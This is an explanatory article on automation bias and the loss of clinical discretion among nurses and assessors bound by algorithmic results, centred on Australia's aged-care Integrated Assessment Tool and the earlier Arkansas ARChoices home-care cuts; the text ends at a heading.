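# Automation bias and loss of clinical skill among nurses and assessors bound by an algorithm's result

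## What does it mean for a nurse or assessor to be bound by an algorithm?

Nurses and care assessors often use software that turns their observations of a person into a result, such as a risk score, a number of weekly hours of help or a funding level. The procedure that produces the result is an algorithm, which may be a set of written rules or a trained AI model. In many settings, professionals can override a result they think is wrong. In some, the law or their employer requires them to follow it anyway.

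Mark Aitken, a registered nurse for 39 years, worked under such a ban in regional Victoria, Australia. He assessed older people for government-funded help at home using the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire whose algorithm assigns each person a funding classification. He estimated in The Guardian's *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is ‘cruel’ and ‘inhumane’* that he disagreed with the tool eight times out of ten. The software had an override button. Neither Aitken nor his manager, who had 25 years' experience of aged care assessment, had permission to use it, according to interview passages reposted in Pam (2026), *Algorithm-based tool for home support funding is cruel and inhumane*. Aitken quit four months after he started using the tool. His figure is an estimate from his own caseload and doesn't show whether he or the algorithm was right.

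The official instructions confirm his account of the button. In Australian aged care, a second official, the delegate, formally makes the decision after the assessor has finished. The instructions for delegates, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), describe a pencil icon beside the classification that opens a box for editing it. A warning there forbids both assessors and delegates to use the box to move someone from one ongoing funding level of Support at Home, the national home care programme, to a higher or lower one.

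The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports the government's reason for this. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told a Senate inquiry that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them.

### Four degrees of compulsion

Staff vary in how free they are to disagree with an algorithm, so findings about one group of nurses don't automatically apply to nurses with more or less freedom.

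The weakest form of binding is advice that staff may ignore. Sepsis alerts and fall-risk algorithms can work this way. *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education* (Hartin and Baretta, 2026) names both as tools already routine in frontline care. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes an imagined ward nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and considers stable, and dismisses it with a click.

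A stricter arrangement lets staff reject the algorithm's advice only on conditions, such as writing down their reasons or getting a doctor to approve. The nurse still makes the final decision, but disagreeing takes extra time. Limongi argues that when a system demands bureaucratic justification for every disagreement, staff learn in practice that agreeing is easier. He wants nurses to log a disagreement with one click, so that the pattern of disagreements can help to recalibrate the model. The Australian portal has a mild version of this arrangement. For the classification changes that the rules permit, the delegate has to select a reason for the override and describe it.

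Advice can also be formally optional but compulsory in practice. An employer might set a target for how often staff follow the tool, discipline those who depart from it, or allow so few minutes per case that nobody can form their own view. None of this would appear in the rulebook. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe how time pressure has this effect on clinicians. A vendor sells a product as decision support, but busy clinicians adopt its recommendations with little or no assessment of their own, and it becomes what they call decision substitution. By their test, a tool substitutes for the decision if no human could examine the factors behind its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame, however the tool is labelled. They argue from incentives and do not measure how often this happens, and the clinicians they describe could still refuse a recommendation if they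 found the time.

When a result is binding, the person using the tool has no authority to replace it, however good her reasons and however much time she has. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that this is the case in Australian aged care, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. A Senate committee has also asked for a change in the law to let clinicians override the results, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The Verge's *A healthcare algorithm started cutting care, and no one knew why* describes an older case from the US state of Arkansas. A nurse had allotted Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, 56 hours of home care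 a week, and in 2016 a newly approved algorithm gave her 32.

Even a simple algorithm can bind an assessor. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains that the IAT turns answers into scores and then applies rules to sort people into eight funding levels. This involves no machine learning. Whether the result is binding depends on the rules people write around the tool, so similar software can be advisory one year and binding another. Assessors could override the IAT's result during a small trial in 2022, an official told the Senate inquiry, but the government later removed that option.

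An override, in the strict sense, replaces the algorithm's result with one's own decision, whereas a correction changes the data and runs the algorithm again. For example, an assessor might record that a woman showers unaided, then change that answer after learning that her daughter stands in the bathroom every morning. Binding systems generally need some way to make such corrections. An Australian delegate who suspects a wrong entry can send the questionnaire back to the assessor for review, though only once. The department has since added a way for assessors to reopen and amend their assessments. Sector experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround. That description is understandable, because the change doesn't help an assessor who has entered every answer accurately and still thinks the classification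 is too low. Older people can ask for an internal review of the decision, but that right gives the assessor no new power.

### What is left of clinical judgement

How much clinical judgement a binding result takes away depends on what that judgement consists of. Nursing schools commonly teach it through a model by the American nursing scholar Christine Tanner. In a talk published by NCSBN, the body that represents US nursing regulators, researchers reported that 65% of the schools in their sample used it. Tanner's *Thinking Like a Nurse* (2006) bases the model on a review of nearly 200 studies. It defines clinical judgement as both a conclusion about a patient's needs or problems and a decision about what to do, which can mean doing nothing, adapting a standard approach or improvising a new one. The *Clinical Judgement Whitepaper* (2023) reproduces this definition.

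Yakima Valley College's *Tanner's Clinical Judgment Model* describes four steps in a nurse's clinical judgment. Noticing is a perceptual grasp of the situation, interpreting is understanding it well enough to respond, responding is deciding on a course of action, and reflecting is looking back on that response and learning from it.

In a hypothetical visit, an assessor meets an 84-year-old widower who tells her he manages perfectly well. She sees a bruise on his forearm and watches him cross the kitchen by gripping the table and then the bench.

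Noticing survives. The algorithm has no eyes, and everything it receives about the bruise and the furniture has to come through her. (It survives less well over the telephone, which is how assessors conduct about 24% of IAT assessments, according to Pugh.)

The assessor still does part of the interpreting. She has to decide whether a man who walks by holding on to furniture counts as walking without help, and that takes clinical skill. Pugh made this point in the department's defence, saying that assessors use their judgement to complete the tool and that the tool is only as strong as the information they put in. The algorithm, not the assessor, then infers from all the findings together how much help the man needs. She can type that he hides his falls from his children, but the algorithm does not use free text. Julia Atkinson, another official, told the senators that such notes were still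 not meaningless, because they help the assessor to write the support plan.

The binding result impairs responding most. The assessor cannot decide the level of funding or how urgently the man should get it, and cannot adapt or improvise on either question, though Tanner counts adapting and improvising as part of judgement. The assessor still handles the support plan and the approval of certain services, within the limits set by the computed result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, which reports the Ombudsman's findings. Atkinson said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers are an accurate picture of the person.

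Assessors bound by an algorithm can still reflect on their decisions, but they may lose the usual prompt to do so. Tanner found that nurses often reflect because their judgement has broken down, and that this reflection builds clinical knowledge. If the widower falls and goes to hospital two months later, an assessor who had set his funding herself would have reason to ask what she had missed. An assessor who passed on a computed level can blame the computation, perhaps correctly. This is an inference from Tanner's model, and assessors may behave differently. Some probably form a private opinion every time and track how it turns out.

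Tanner's model fits assessors imperfectly. Tanner concluded that sound judgement depends partly on knowing the patient and how he typically responds. A ward or community nurse can learn this over time, but an assessor who visits once mostly cannot. Many assessors are also not nurses, although Tanner thought the model might apply in other clinical disciplines. Some parts of the model's four steps were already limited in assessment work before algorithms were introduced.

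### Two meanings of deskilling

HelloCare (2025) reported that frontline workers and other critics describe the IAT as a black box that diminishes professional judgement. This kind of complaint is often called deskilling, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean that a worker loses an ability because she no longer uses it, or that someone redesigns a job to require less ability from whoever does it.

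Clinical assessors in Australia used to decide what funding a person needed to live safely at home. Now, according to *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* in Pearls and Irritations, they enter information into a computer and the algorithm decides. Anyone can confirm this change by reading the rules, without observing any assessors, so it is not evidence that assessors have become worse at judging need. Aitken's complaint, if anything, suggests the opposite, since a nurse who disagrees with the tool in most of his cases clearly still has his own judgement, good or bad.

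To show that ability had faded, a researcher would have to test the same people without the tool, before and after a long period of working under it, and compare them with similar people who had kept their discretion. Finding a loss of ability would not prove that the job had been redesigned, because a nurse whose duties have not changed can also lose skill by relying on a monitor. Redesign quite plausibly leads to lost ability over the years, especially among recruits who have never made the decision themselves, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

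### Automation bias without a choice

Much of the worry about judgement and machines is about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. This leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of discharge software that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy although he cannot walk on level surfaces and has to climb stairs to reach both his front door and his bed. The stairs may not be in the data. A nurse who arranges that discharge without asking about his home has made an error of commission.

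An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Limongi's example is a novice who notices a patient getting subtly worse but delays telling anyone because the system has not flagged the change. The example comes from an editorial, so it illustrates the term but is not evidence of how common the error is.

Both of these nurses could have acted differently. One could have asked about the stairs and held up the discharge, and the other could have picked up the telephone. Automation bias requires this kind of choice, because it means giving a machine's advice too much weight when you are free to decide how much to give it. Aitken gave the IAT very little weight, and its results went through anyway. He describes obedience, which can leave an older person with the same wrong level of funding but is a different failure with a different remedy. Training in scepticism may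 help a nurse who trusts the software too much, but it won't help one who is already sceptical and has no authority to overrule it.

Research on automation bias is hard to use to predict what happens to staff who are bound by an algorithm's result. Experiments that give nurses wrong advice measure how often they accept it when they could refuse. Where the law doesn't let staff refuse, the acceptance rate is 100% whether or not they believe the result.

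The research is still relevant, because bound staff keep some choices. HelloCare reported that the IAT fills in some answers in advance from an earlier screening. An assessor who is free to check these answers but leaves a wrong one in place because it is already on the screen has shown automation bias in the ordinary sense. Checking could also decline without any trust in the machine, because an assessor may stop working out what a person needs if her conclusion will change nothing. To an observer, she would look much like a colleague who believes whatever result the software gives, and only research on bound staff could distinguish the two.

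## How does Australia's aged care algorithm decide, and how did assessors lose the power to override it?

The IAT is a rules-based tool, not a trained AI model. It applies fixed instructions to the answers, so two assessors who enter identical answers get identical results. When a reporter put "AI" in a headline about the tool, the department replied that it was simply a "classification algorithm", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* also describes a rules-based algorithm.

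### From the interview to the delegate's signature

An assessment begins with a conversation, in person or by telephone. Atkinson told the Senate inquiry that it can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic. The assessor works through the questionnaire and, where needed, uses one or more of the 11 clinically validated tests built into it. The version that assessors tried out in 2023 included a mobility index, a depression scale, two incontinence scales, a general practitioner's test of cognition and a separate cognition test for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Assessors give many of these tests only to people who meet set criteria. These details come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal emails, briefing notes and reports released under freedom of information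 law.

The assessor can also type notes in free-text fields. Assessors in the trials told the department that they valued these fields, but Atkinson said that feeding them into the algorithm was "not practical". If an assessor notes that a man leaves the gas on, that danger therefore affects his funding only if a scored question also captures it. Senator David Pocock asked the officials how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or its priority. Atkinson replied that an assessment is about more than those two things.

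When the answers are complete, the assessor runs the tool. EconoTimes reports that one algorithm then sets the person's classification and another sets their priority category, which determines how long they wait. The classification algorithm can find someone ineligible for ongoing home support, place them in the Commonwealth Home Support Program, which provides entry-level services, or assign them one of the eight Support at Home levels. These levels range from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an April 2026 commentary in the Hindustan Times. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

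The assessor sits down with the older person to write a support plan only after this. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, argues in her submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that a true needs-based assessment would establish what support a person requires, which services would provide it and what those services cost. The algorithm skips these steps and assigns a funding level. Even an excellent support plan might therefore cost more than the funding covers, and people may have to cut their care to fit the money.

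In the last step, a delegate approves access to services and decides the classification level under the Aged Care Act 2024, as an official explained in an email of 14 October 2025 that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released. The Act requires delegates to follow criteria in regulations called the Aged Care Rules 2025, and section 81-10 contains those for ongoing home support. So a human makes the decision, but once the answers are entered, only one decision is lawful.

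Pocock asked what the delegates were for. Atkinson called them "a point of check and balance" and said they make sure assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. The officials could not tell the senators how many times a delegate had challenged an outcome. A delegate who finds an error after the decision has 42 days to request a correction. The older person has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask for a review.

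### Physical function comes first

The department's briefing notes from October 2025 describe the classification algorithm as working on three levels. The first is the person's functional abilities, meaning what they can do. The second is how well existing help meets their functional needs. The third is "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

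The Inspector-General objects to this order. She says the algorithm gives disproportionate weight to functional independence at the start, so people who move well, or can shower and dress themselves, may be heading for a low funding level before the calculation accounts for cognitive impairment. The algorithm may treat someone with dementia as independent because they can physically do a task, although they lack the judgement to do it safely without supervision.

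An 81-year-old woman with dementia might walk well and be able to wash, dress and cook, but forget that the stove is on, so her husband no longer leaves her alone in the kitchen. Her physical abilities point to a low level. Her husband's supervision may count as help that already meets her needs, even though it keeps him from going out. If her dementia counts only as a compounding factor, it has to raise her from that low starting point. A nurse who visited could see all of this and describe it in the support plan, but under the current rules she could not raise the level because of it.

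A telephone assessment makes this distortion worse because it relies on what the person discloses, and many assessors have told the Inspector-General that older people often understate the help they need. The woman could truthfully say on the telephone that she cooks for herself without mentioning the help she needs.

The Inspector-General has not measured how often any of this happens. Her submission cites media coverage and anecdotal accounts from across the sector, and people with a bad result have more reason to contact her office than people with a good one. Her account of the order of the calculation is better supported, because it matches the department's description.

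How much dementia can add to a person's level is harder to establish. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official explained to colleagues that the Rules set out the parts of the algorithm that deal with functional abilities and existing help. The Rules do not specify the regression equations that handle the compounding factors. A regression equation gives each factor a numerical weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally estimate these weights from data, but once the weights are set, the equation is as fixed as any other rule. Someone reading the Rules in 2025 could therefore see how the woman's mobility counted towards her level, but not the weight of any compounding factor.

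The same official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later, EconoTimes reports, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. Both descriptions can be true. A statistician who has a regression equation can understand how it works, which might not be the case with a large neural network, but assessors and older people can't examine an equation that nobody outside the department has seen.

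The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. That standard is demanding but sensible, because if a statistician can calculate a person's level by hand from their answers and get the same result as the software, an assessor who disagrees with the result can at least find out which answer produced it.

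A reproducible result can still be wrong. The Hindustan Times commentary says that designers would ideally build such a tool by assessing a large number of people, recording the care they needed, and checking whether the services they received led to good outcomes. It reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this for the IAT. Instead, experts looked at assessment answers and scored the support they thought each person would need. Experts can disagree about such scores. Each of the 11 validated tests also has an error rate, and the commentary argues that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests.

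If the commentary is right about how the designers set the levels, an assessor who disagrees with the algorithm is partly disagreeing with the professional opinions of experts who scored cases in advance and never met the person. The experts' opinions have the advantage of applying to everyone in the same way, while the assessor, who has met the person, can consider what the questionnaire leaves out.

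### How the priority points add up

The priority algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand. The Inspector-General's submission lists the points that section 87-5 of the Rules assigns.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs urgent access to ongoing home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
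| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or a remote area | 1 |
| Has a diagnosis of motor neurone disease (since 6 June 2026) | 5 |

Five or more points put a person in the urgent category, four in high, two or three in medium, and one or none in standard.

Before June 2026, a man with motor neurone disease, a progressive illness that takes away the use of the muscles, could be rated medium priority even if the assessor recorded that he urgently needed help at home. If he lived with his wife and his mind was clear, he would score 2 points for the urgent need and nothing for anything else, and his estimated wait would be six to seven months. Living alone would raise his score to 3 but leave him in the same category. An assessor who could see that he would lose his remaining strength within six months would already have used the only item that expresses urgency, and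 it gave him less than half the points required for the urgent category.

The government amended the Rules on 6 June 2026 so that anyone with the diagnosis at the time of assessment receives 5 points. The man now qualifies as urgent whatever his household circumstances, and should get access to care within a month. People in the urgent category always receive their full approved amount, while the government may start people in other categories on interim funding of 60%, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). At level 8, interim funding would be about A$46,900 a year instead of A$78,106.

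The amendment helps only people with one diagnosis. A woman with another rapidly progressing illness, the same kind of household and an equally urgent need still scores 2, unless she qualifies for the separate End-of-Life Pathway. Social Mag reports one family's complaint to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. One complaint can't show how common such cases are, but the points system can easily produce them.

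Most people could not reach the urgent category without the new provision. Someone who lives alone, has dementia and urgently needs help scores 4, which is high priority. To score 5, that person must also be Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, be homeless or at risk of it, or have waited more than six months in a rural or remote area. A non-Indigenous person with secure housing in a city can score no higher than 4, however urgent their needs and whatever the assessor thinks.

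The waiting list reflects this. On 31 December 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people waiting were in the urgent category, about one in a thousand, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care. That figure somewhat understates how many people are classified as urgent, because they should leave the list within a month, while others wait most of a year. The share of newly released places is a better guide. In the first three months of 2026, 1% of places went to people in the urgent category and 4.4% to those in the high category. With 79,145 places released that quarter, about 800 would have gone to urgent cases.

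The Inspector-General calls the points system "crude and simplistic" and suspects that it suits the government, since tighter criteria give it more time to release places. She acknowledges that aged care funding is finite. Some people have to wait under any system, and giving more of them urgent status would not by itself create more places. Her stronger complaint is that the points don't identify the people who would be harmed most by waiting. Living alone counts for half as much as an urgent need, and the list doesn't include the severity of an illness, apart from motor neurone disease.

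### How the override disappeared

The department began building prototypes of the IAT in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Assessors could still override the result in this trial, The Medical Republic reports. This shows that the designers once thought an override was compatible with the tool. The trial can't show how often assessors would have overridden the result for a real client, or whether their decisions would have been better, because the actors followed a script and no one's care depended on the outcome.

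A much larger trial began in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments of real people, and the department planned to use the data to refine its classification system. It hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose. The firm's review, released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, covered the data but not the modelling. The reviewers assumed that the classification system would at first run alongside funding assessments without directly determining anyone's funding, and wrote that such a trial period was prudent.

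The reviewers also understood that the model would undergo substantial testing before the government used it, and that the results would inform how far a human decision-maker kept final responsibility for funding. They wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to take the human out of the decision, and they urged the department not to rely solely on their opinion.

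The reviewers also observed that very few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, which bears on the worry about dementia. The department noticed this and, partway through, reminded assessors how important the tests were. If the designers later used the trial data to set the weight of cognitive impairment, they had fewer cognition results than the total of 22,002 suggests. The reviewers did not draw that conclusion, and data from later assessments may have filled the gap.

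The reviewers had left the question open, but the Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Pugh said the decision to use an algorithm had gone through the normal budget process and the decision to remove the override was "made by government". He and Atkinson defended the removal on grounds of consistency, but neither named a minister or pointed to a test that had prompted it.

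Assessors did not learn of the change for well over a year. In April 2025 the government released the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), which already had a section 81-10 for ongoing home support and a definition of compounding factors. An assessor would have needed to read the draft as closely as a lawyer to realise that it might not let her make her own decision. Guidance issued in May 2025 still included an override.

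In October, as the launch of Support at Home approached, senior officials were emailing each other about what to tell people. On 14 October Rachel Blackwood, who ran the branch responsible for assessments, sent Pugh "dot points on override" marked as highly important. On 19 October a colleague commented on draft instructions for various scenarios, warning that they "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of the exchange before releasing it, partly on grounds of legal privilege, so it is unclear what the problem was. Officials were evidently still working through legal questions about the scheme less than a fortnight before it took effect.

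The department planned to publish a new version of the assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch. A draft message to accompany it set out the remaining uses of the override. Assessors could still depart from the IAT's outcome to recommend short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care where the person was not also getting ongoing home support. They could not use the override to, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. The message listed these limits among the points the manual would "clarify".

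Officials also prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations on the same day. Callers were to say that the IAT outcome "must be accepted" if an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support. They were to explain that section 81-10 was prescriptive and allowed no other classification, and that the update rested on "clear legal guidance". A short meeting with the organisations' managers would follow in the week beginning 3 November, after the rule had taken effect. The talking points described the permitted uses as "now" limited, which suggests that assessors previously had more discretion.

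The briefing notes for these calls were franker than the message. Officials expected one question to begin, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Whoever drafted the answer did not dispute the premise, but cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the judgement that assessors use in completing the questionnaire, and promised that the department would monitor the algorithm and update it regularly. Officials also expected to be asked whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The prepared answer was no, though assessors should consider using the culturally appropriate tests.

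According to the notes, the software would let anyone press the button and would only ask for a reason. The department would monitor how each organisation used the function and deal with improper use through "contract management activities", at first in a supportive and educational way. This gave the organisations a strong incentive to police their own staff. According to the ANAO, the department had awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total in December 2024. Aitken still had an override button on his screen because a few uses for it remained.

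Some of the people who worked on the tool did not expect it to become a prescriptive algorithm. Lynda Henderson, one of its designers, said she felt "fury" that it had, the Hindustan Times reports. Senate estimates hearings revealed that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed, or trialled the algorithm before the rollout, according to Aged Care Guide.

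The claim that there was no trial probably refers to the finished algorithm. In the 22,002 assessments in 2023, assessors tried out the questions, and the designers used the answers to build a classification system. Trialling the finished algorithm would have meant running it on new cases before it determined anyone's funding and comparing its levels with what those people turned out to need. Taylor Fry's reviewers expected testing of the model to come next. The department says that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm, so the department did more than collect the original data, although using new data to change an algorithm is not the same as checking whether its results are right.

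### What the Ombudsman found

Complaints about the system grew over the following months. In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was alluding to Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose automated system miscalculated welfare debts. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April and published his report on 26 October 2026.

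He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he was especially critical of its grasp of the law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that officials had not understood important parts of the law they had drawn up, and perhaps still didn't. If he is right, the "clear legal guidance" that officials meant to cite to the assessment organisations was less clear than that phrase suggests. He too reads the law as making the results binding for eligibility and priority as well as funding, so he did not conclude that assessors had been free to override them all along.

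He found that the public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a way to seek review, a plain-language explanation, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The department had followed neither recommendation, EconoTimes reports.

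Anderson also examined the department's claims about testing. The trials and consultations it cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Public statements had given the impression that they concerned the current model, on which there had been no meaningful consultation, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. This weakens the answer officials had prepared for sceptical assessors in October 2025, because although the 22,000 assessments did take place, the law at that time still left funding decisions to people.

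Another finding was that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications that the system requires, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts. This could be an argument against giving assessors more power now, but it also weakens the case for a binding result, because the algorithm depends entirely on what assessors enter. If an unqualified assessor misjudges how safely a man walks, the algorithm will turn that error into a funding level that a better-qualified delegate has no authority to change.

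The investigation did not test clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. According to Orange City Life, Anderson said many of the outcomes in question were inappropriate, but calculating a rate would require a sample of cases and an independent judgement of each. The department has not published an accuracy figure that would answer the complaints either.

Anderson's conclusion that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency doesn't depend on such a figure. The government bound assessors mainly for the sake of consistency, but fixed rules ensure only that the same answers always lead to the same level. They don't ensure that two people with the same needs get the same answers, particularly if one assessor visits the home and another telephones, or that the level is enough to live on safely. Anderson recommended that the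 law allow delegates to substitute their own decision in some cases. He also asked for an independent clinical evaluation of the algorithm, which by then had been setting people's funding for almost a year.

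## Where else have nurses and care assessors been held to an algorithm's result?

Nearly ten years before Australia launched Support at Home, the US state of Arkansas made a similar change. Its nurses had visited older and disabled people at home and decided how many hours of paid help each should get. From January 2016 an algorithm set the hours, and the nurses had no authority to change the result.

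Other American organisations have held their staff less strictly to an algorithm's result. Staff at a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth could ask for more care than an algorithm forecast, but internal documents show performance targets that discouraged them from asking. Hospitals use alerts and scores, and whether nurses can reject them depends on the employer.

Most of what is known about these arrangements, none of which was set up as an experiment, comes from lawsuits, journalists and surveys. These sources can show how much freedom staff had and what happened to patients, but nobody tested whether the staff became worse at their jobs.

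### Arkansas

Until 2013 Arkansas used a paper form to check whether someone qualified for home care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It then switched to an electronic questionnaire, still only to check eligibility. In January 2016 the state merged two home care schemes into ARChoices and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups to set each person's hours of care from their questionnaire answers, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

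The algorithm was a set of written rules, about 20 pages long when printed. An assessor asked a long list of questions, but only about 60 counted towards the hours, including questions about fever, weight loss and ventilator use. The rules worked like a flowchart, in which each answer determined the next branch until the person reached a group with a set number of hours.

InterRAI, an international nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the groups. It set only the proportions of care between them; people in one group might get two or three times as much care as people in another, for example. Arkansas chose the actual hours. A nurse who thought someone's hours were too low might therefore have been disagreeing with the classification, the state's budget, or both.

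For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one of a handful of questions meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. The nurse still chose the score, which gave her some influence in principle, but she could only guess at the consequences. Nurses did not know how the algorithm worked, and senior officials testified that they could not explain it either, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law firm that represented people whose hours the state had cut.

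In 2016, an assessor visited Tammy Dobbs, whose cerebral palsy had left her in a wheelchair with stiffened hands. The assessor typed in her answers and told her that her 56 hours of care a week would fall to 32, though her condition had not improved. Dobbs pleaded with the woman, but neither of them seemed to understand what had happened. Under the new system, most people could get no more than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as relying on a machine to breathe, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. So Dobbs was unlikely to keep her 56 hours, whatever the assessor thought of her needs.

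Dobbs lost 43% of her hours, which was also the average loss among seven people who sued the state in 2017 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight*, 2017). People with large losses are the most likely to sue, so the average for all participants was probably smaller. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47% of participants had their hours cut, which is a better guide to the scale.

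Even an accurate algorithm would have cut hours if some nurses had been too generous, so a cut does not prove an error. State officials said that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and arbitrariness, and that many people had gained hours under the new system. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias and no data on the gains and losses.

The algorithm Arkansas was running made errors even by its own rules. This emerged in a federal lawsuit brought on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, whose hours of care had fallen from 46 to 35. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who is now InterRAI's president, whether he could work out the right group from a person's assessment himself. Fries looked over the numbers for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the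 state told the court there had been a mistake and Jacobs would get her hours back.

The state's software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported that the omission had harmed about 19% of beneficiaries, although he did not call it an error. He considered the choice between the two versions marginal, and New York used the same version as the state. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president acknowledged this mistake.

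De Liban told the court that nobody in the agency had caught the first problem until his side had spent hundreds of hours litigating. Nurses were in a position to notice that something was wrong, because they saw people whose hours were falling while their health stayed the same. According to De Liban, they told their clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." A nurse who could override the result could have restored Jacobs's hours without knowing anything about diabetes codes. But she might have left the fault in place for everyone else, since correcting one result doesn't reveal what caused the error.

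Appeals rarely helped. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were clients of De Liban's organisation who contested the procedure. An ordinary applicant had no way to find a coding error in software that officials themselves could not explain.

The courts ruled on how the state had introduced the algorithm, not on whether it set hours better than nurses did. In 2016 the federal judge ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of the change. Seven people sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that officials had not properly announced the new rules before adopting them. Judge Wendell Griffen restored their hours while the case continued, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order that November, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*. In May 2018 Griffen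 barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rules properly, a decision that affected about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018).

De Liban argued that the state could go back to letting nurses decide. The following month, George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, wrote in an email that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic questionnaire before 2016. Meanwhile, the department said it had no lawful way to set hours, with 870 applications waiting and 1,360 people due for their annual assessment.

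The state restored Dobbs's hours after the federal ruling, cut them again once it had rewritten its notices, and reinstated them while she was appealing. De Liban says this last change came around the time officials discovered the cerebral palsy fault.

Other recipients sued over how the state made its cuts. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a case brought for a 71-year-old woman with leukaemia, whose weekly hours had fallen from 33 to 24. Her lawyers said the department was improperly reducing the care of people who had appealed, and was still not giving them adequate notice. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the state agreed to pay that sum to settle a suit by three disabled people, and to change its procedures to prevent improper benefit cuts. None of these outcomes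 required the state to give the decision back to nurses.

This is the American case closest to Australia's. In both places, a government bound its assessors to the algorithm's result for consistency, and a rule rather than a manager prevented them from changing it. Fries himself thought the Arkansas version went too far. He says he advises governments to let people adjust the results somewhat and to phase in any cuts, and that Arkansas ignored this advice.

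### nH Predict

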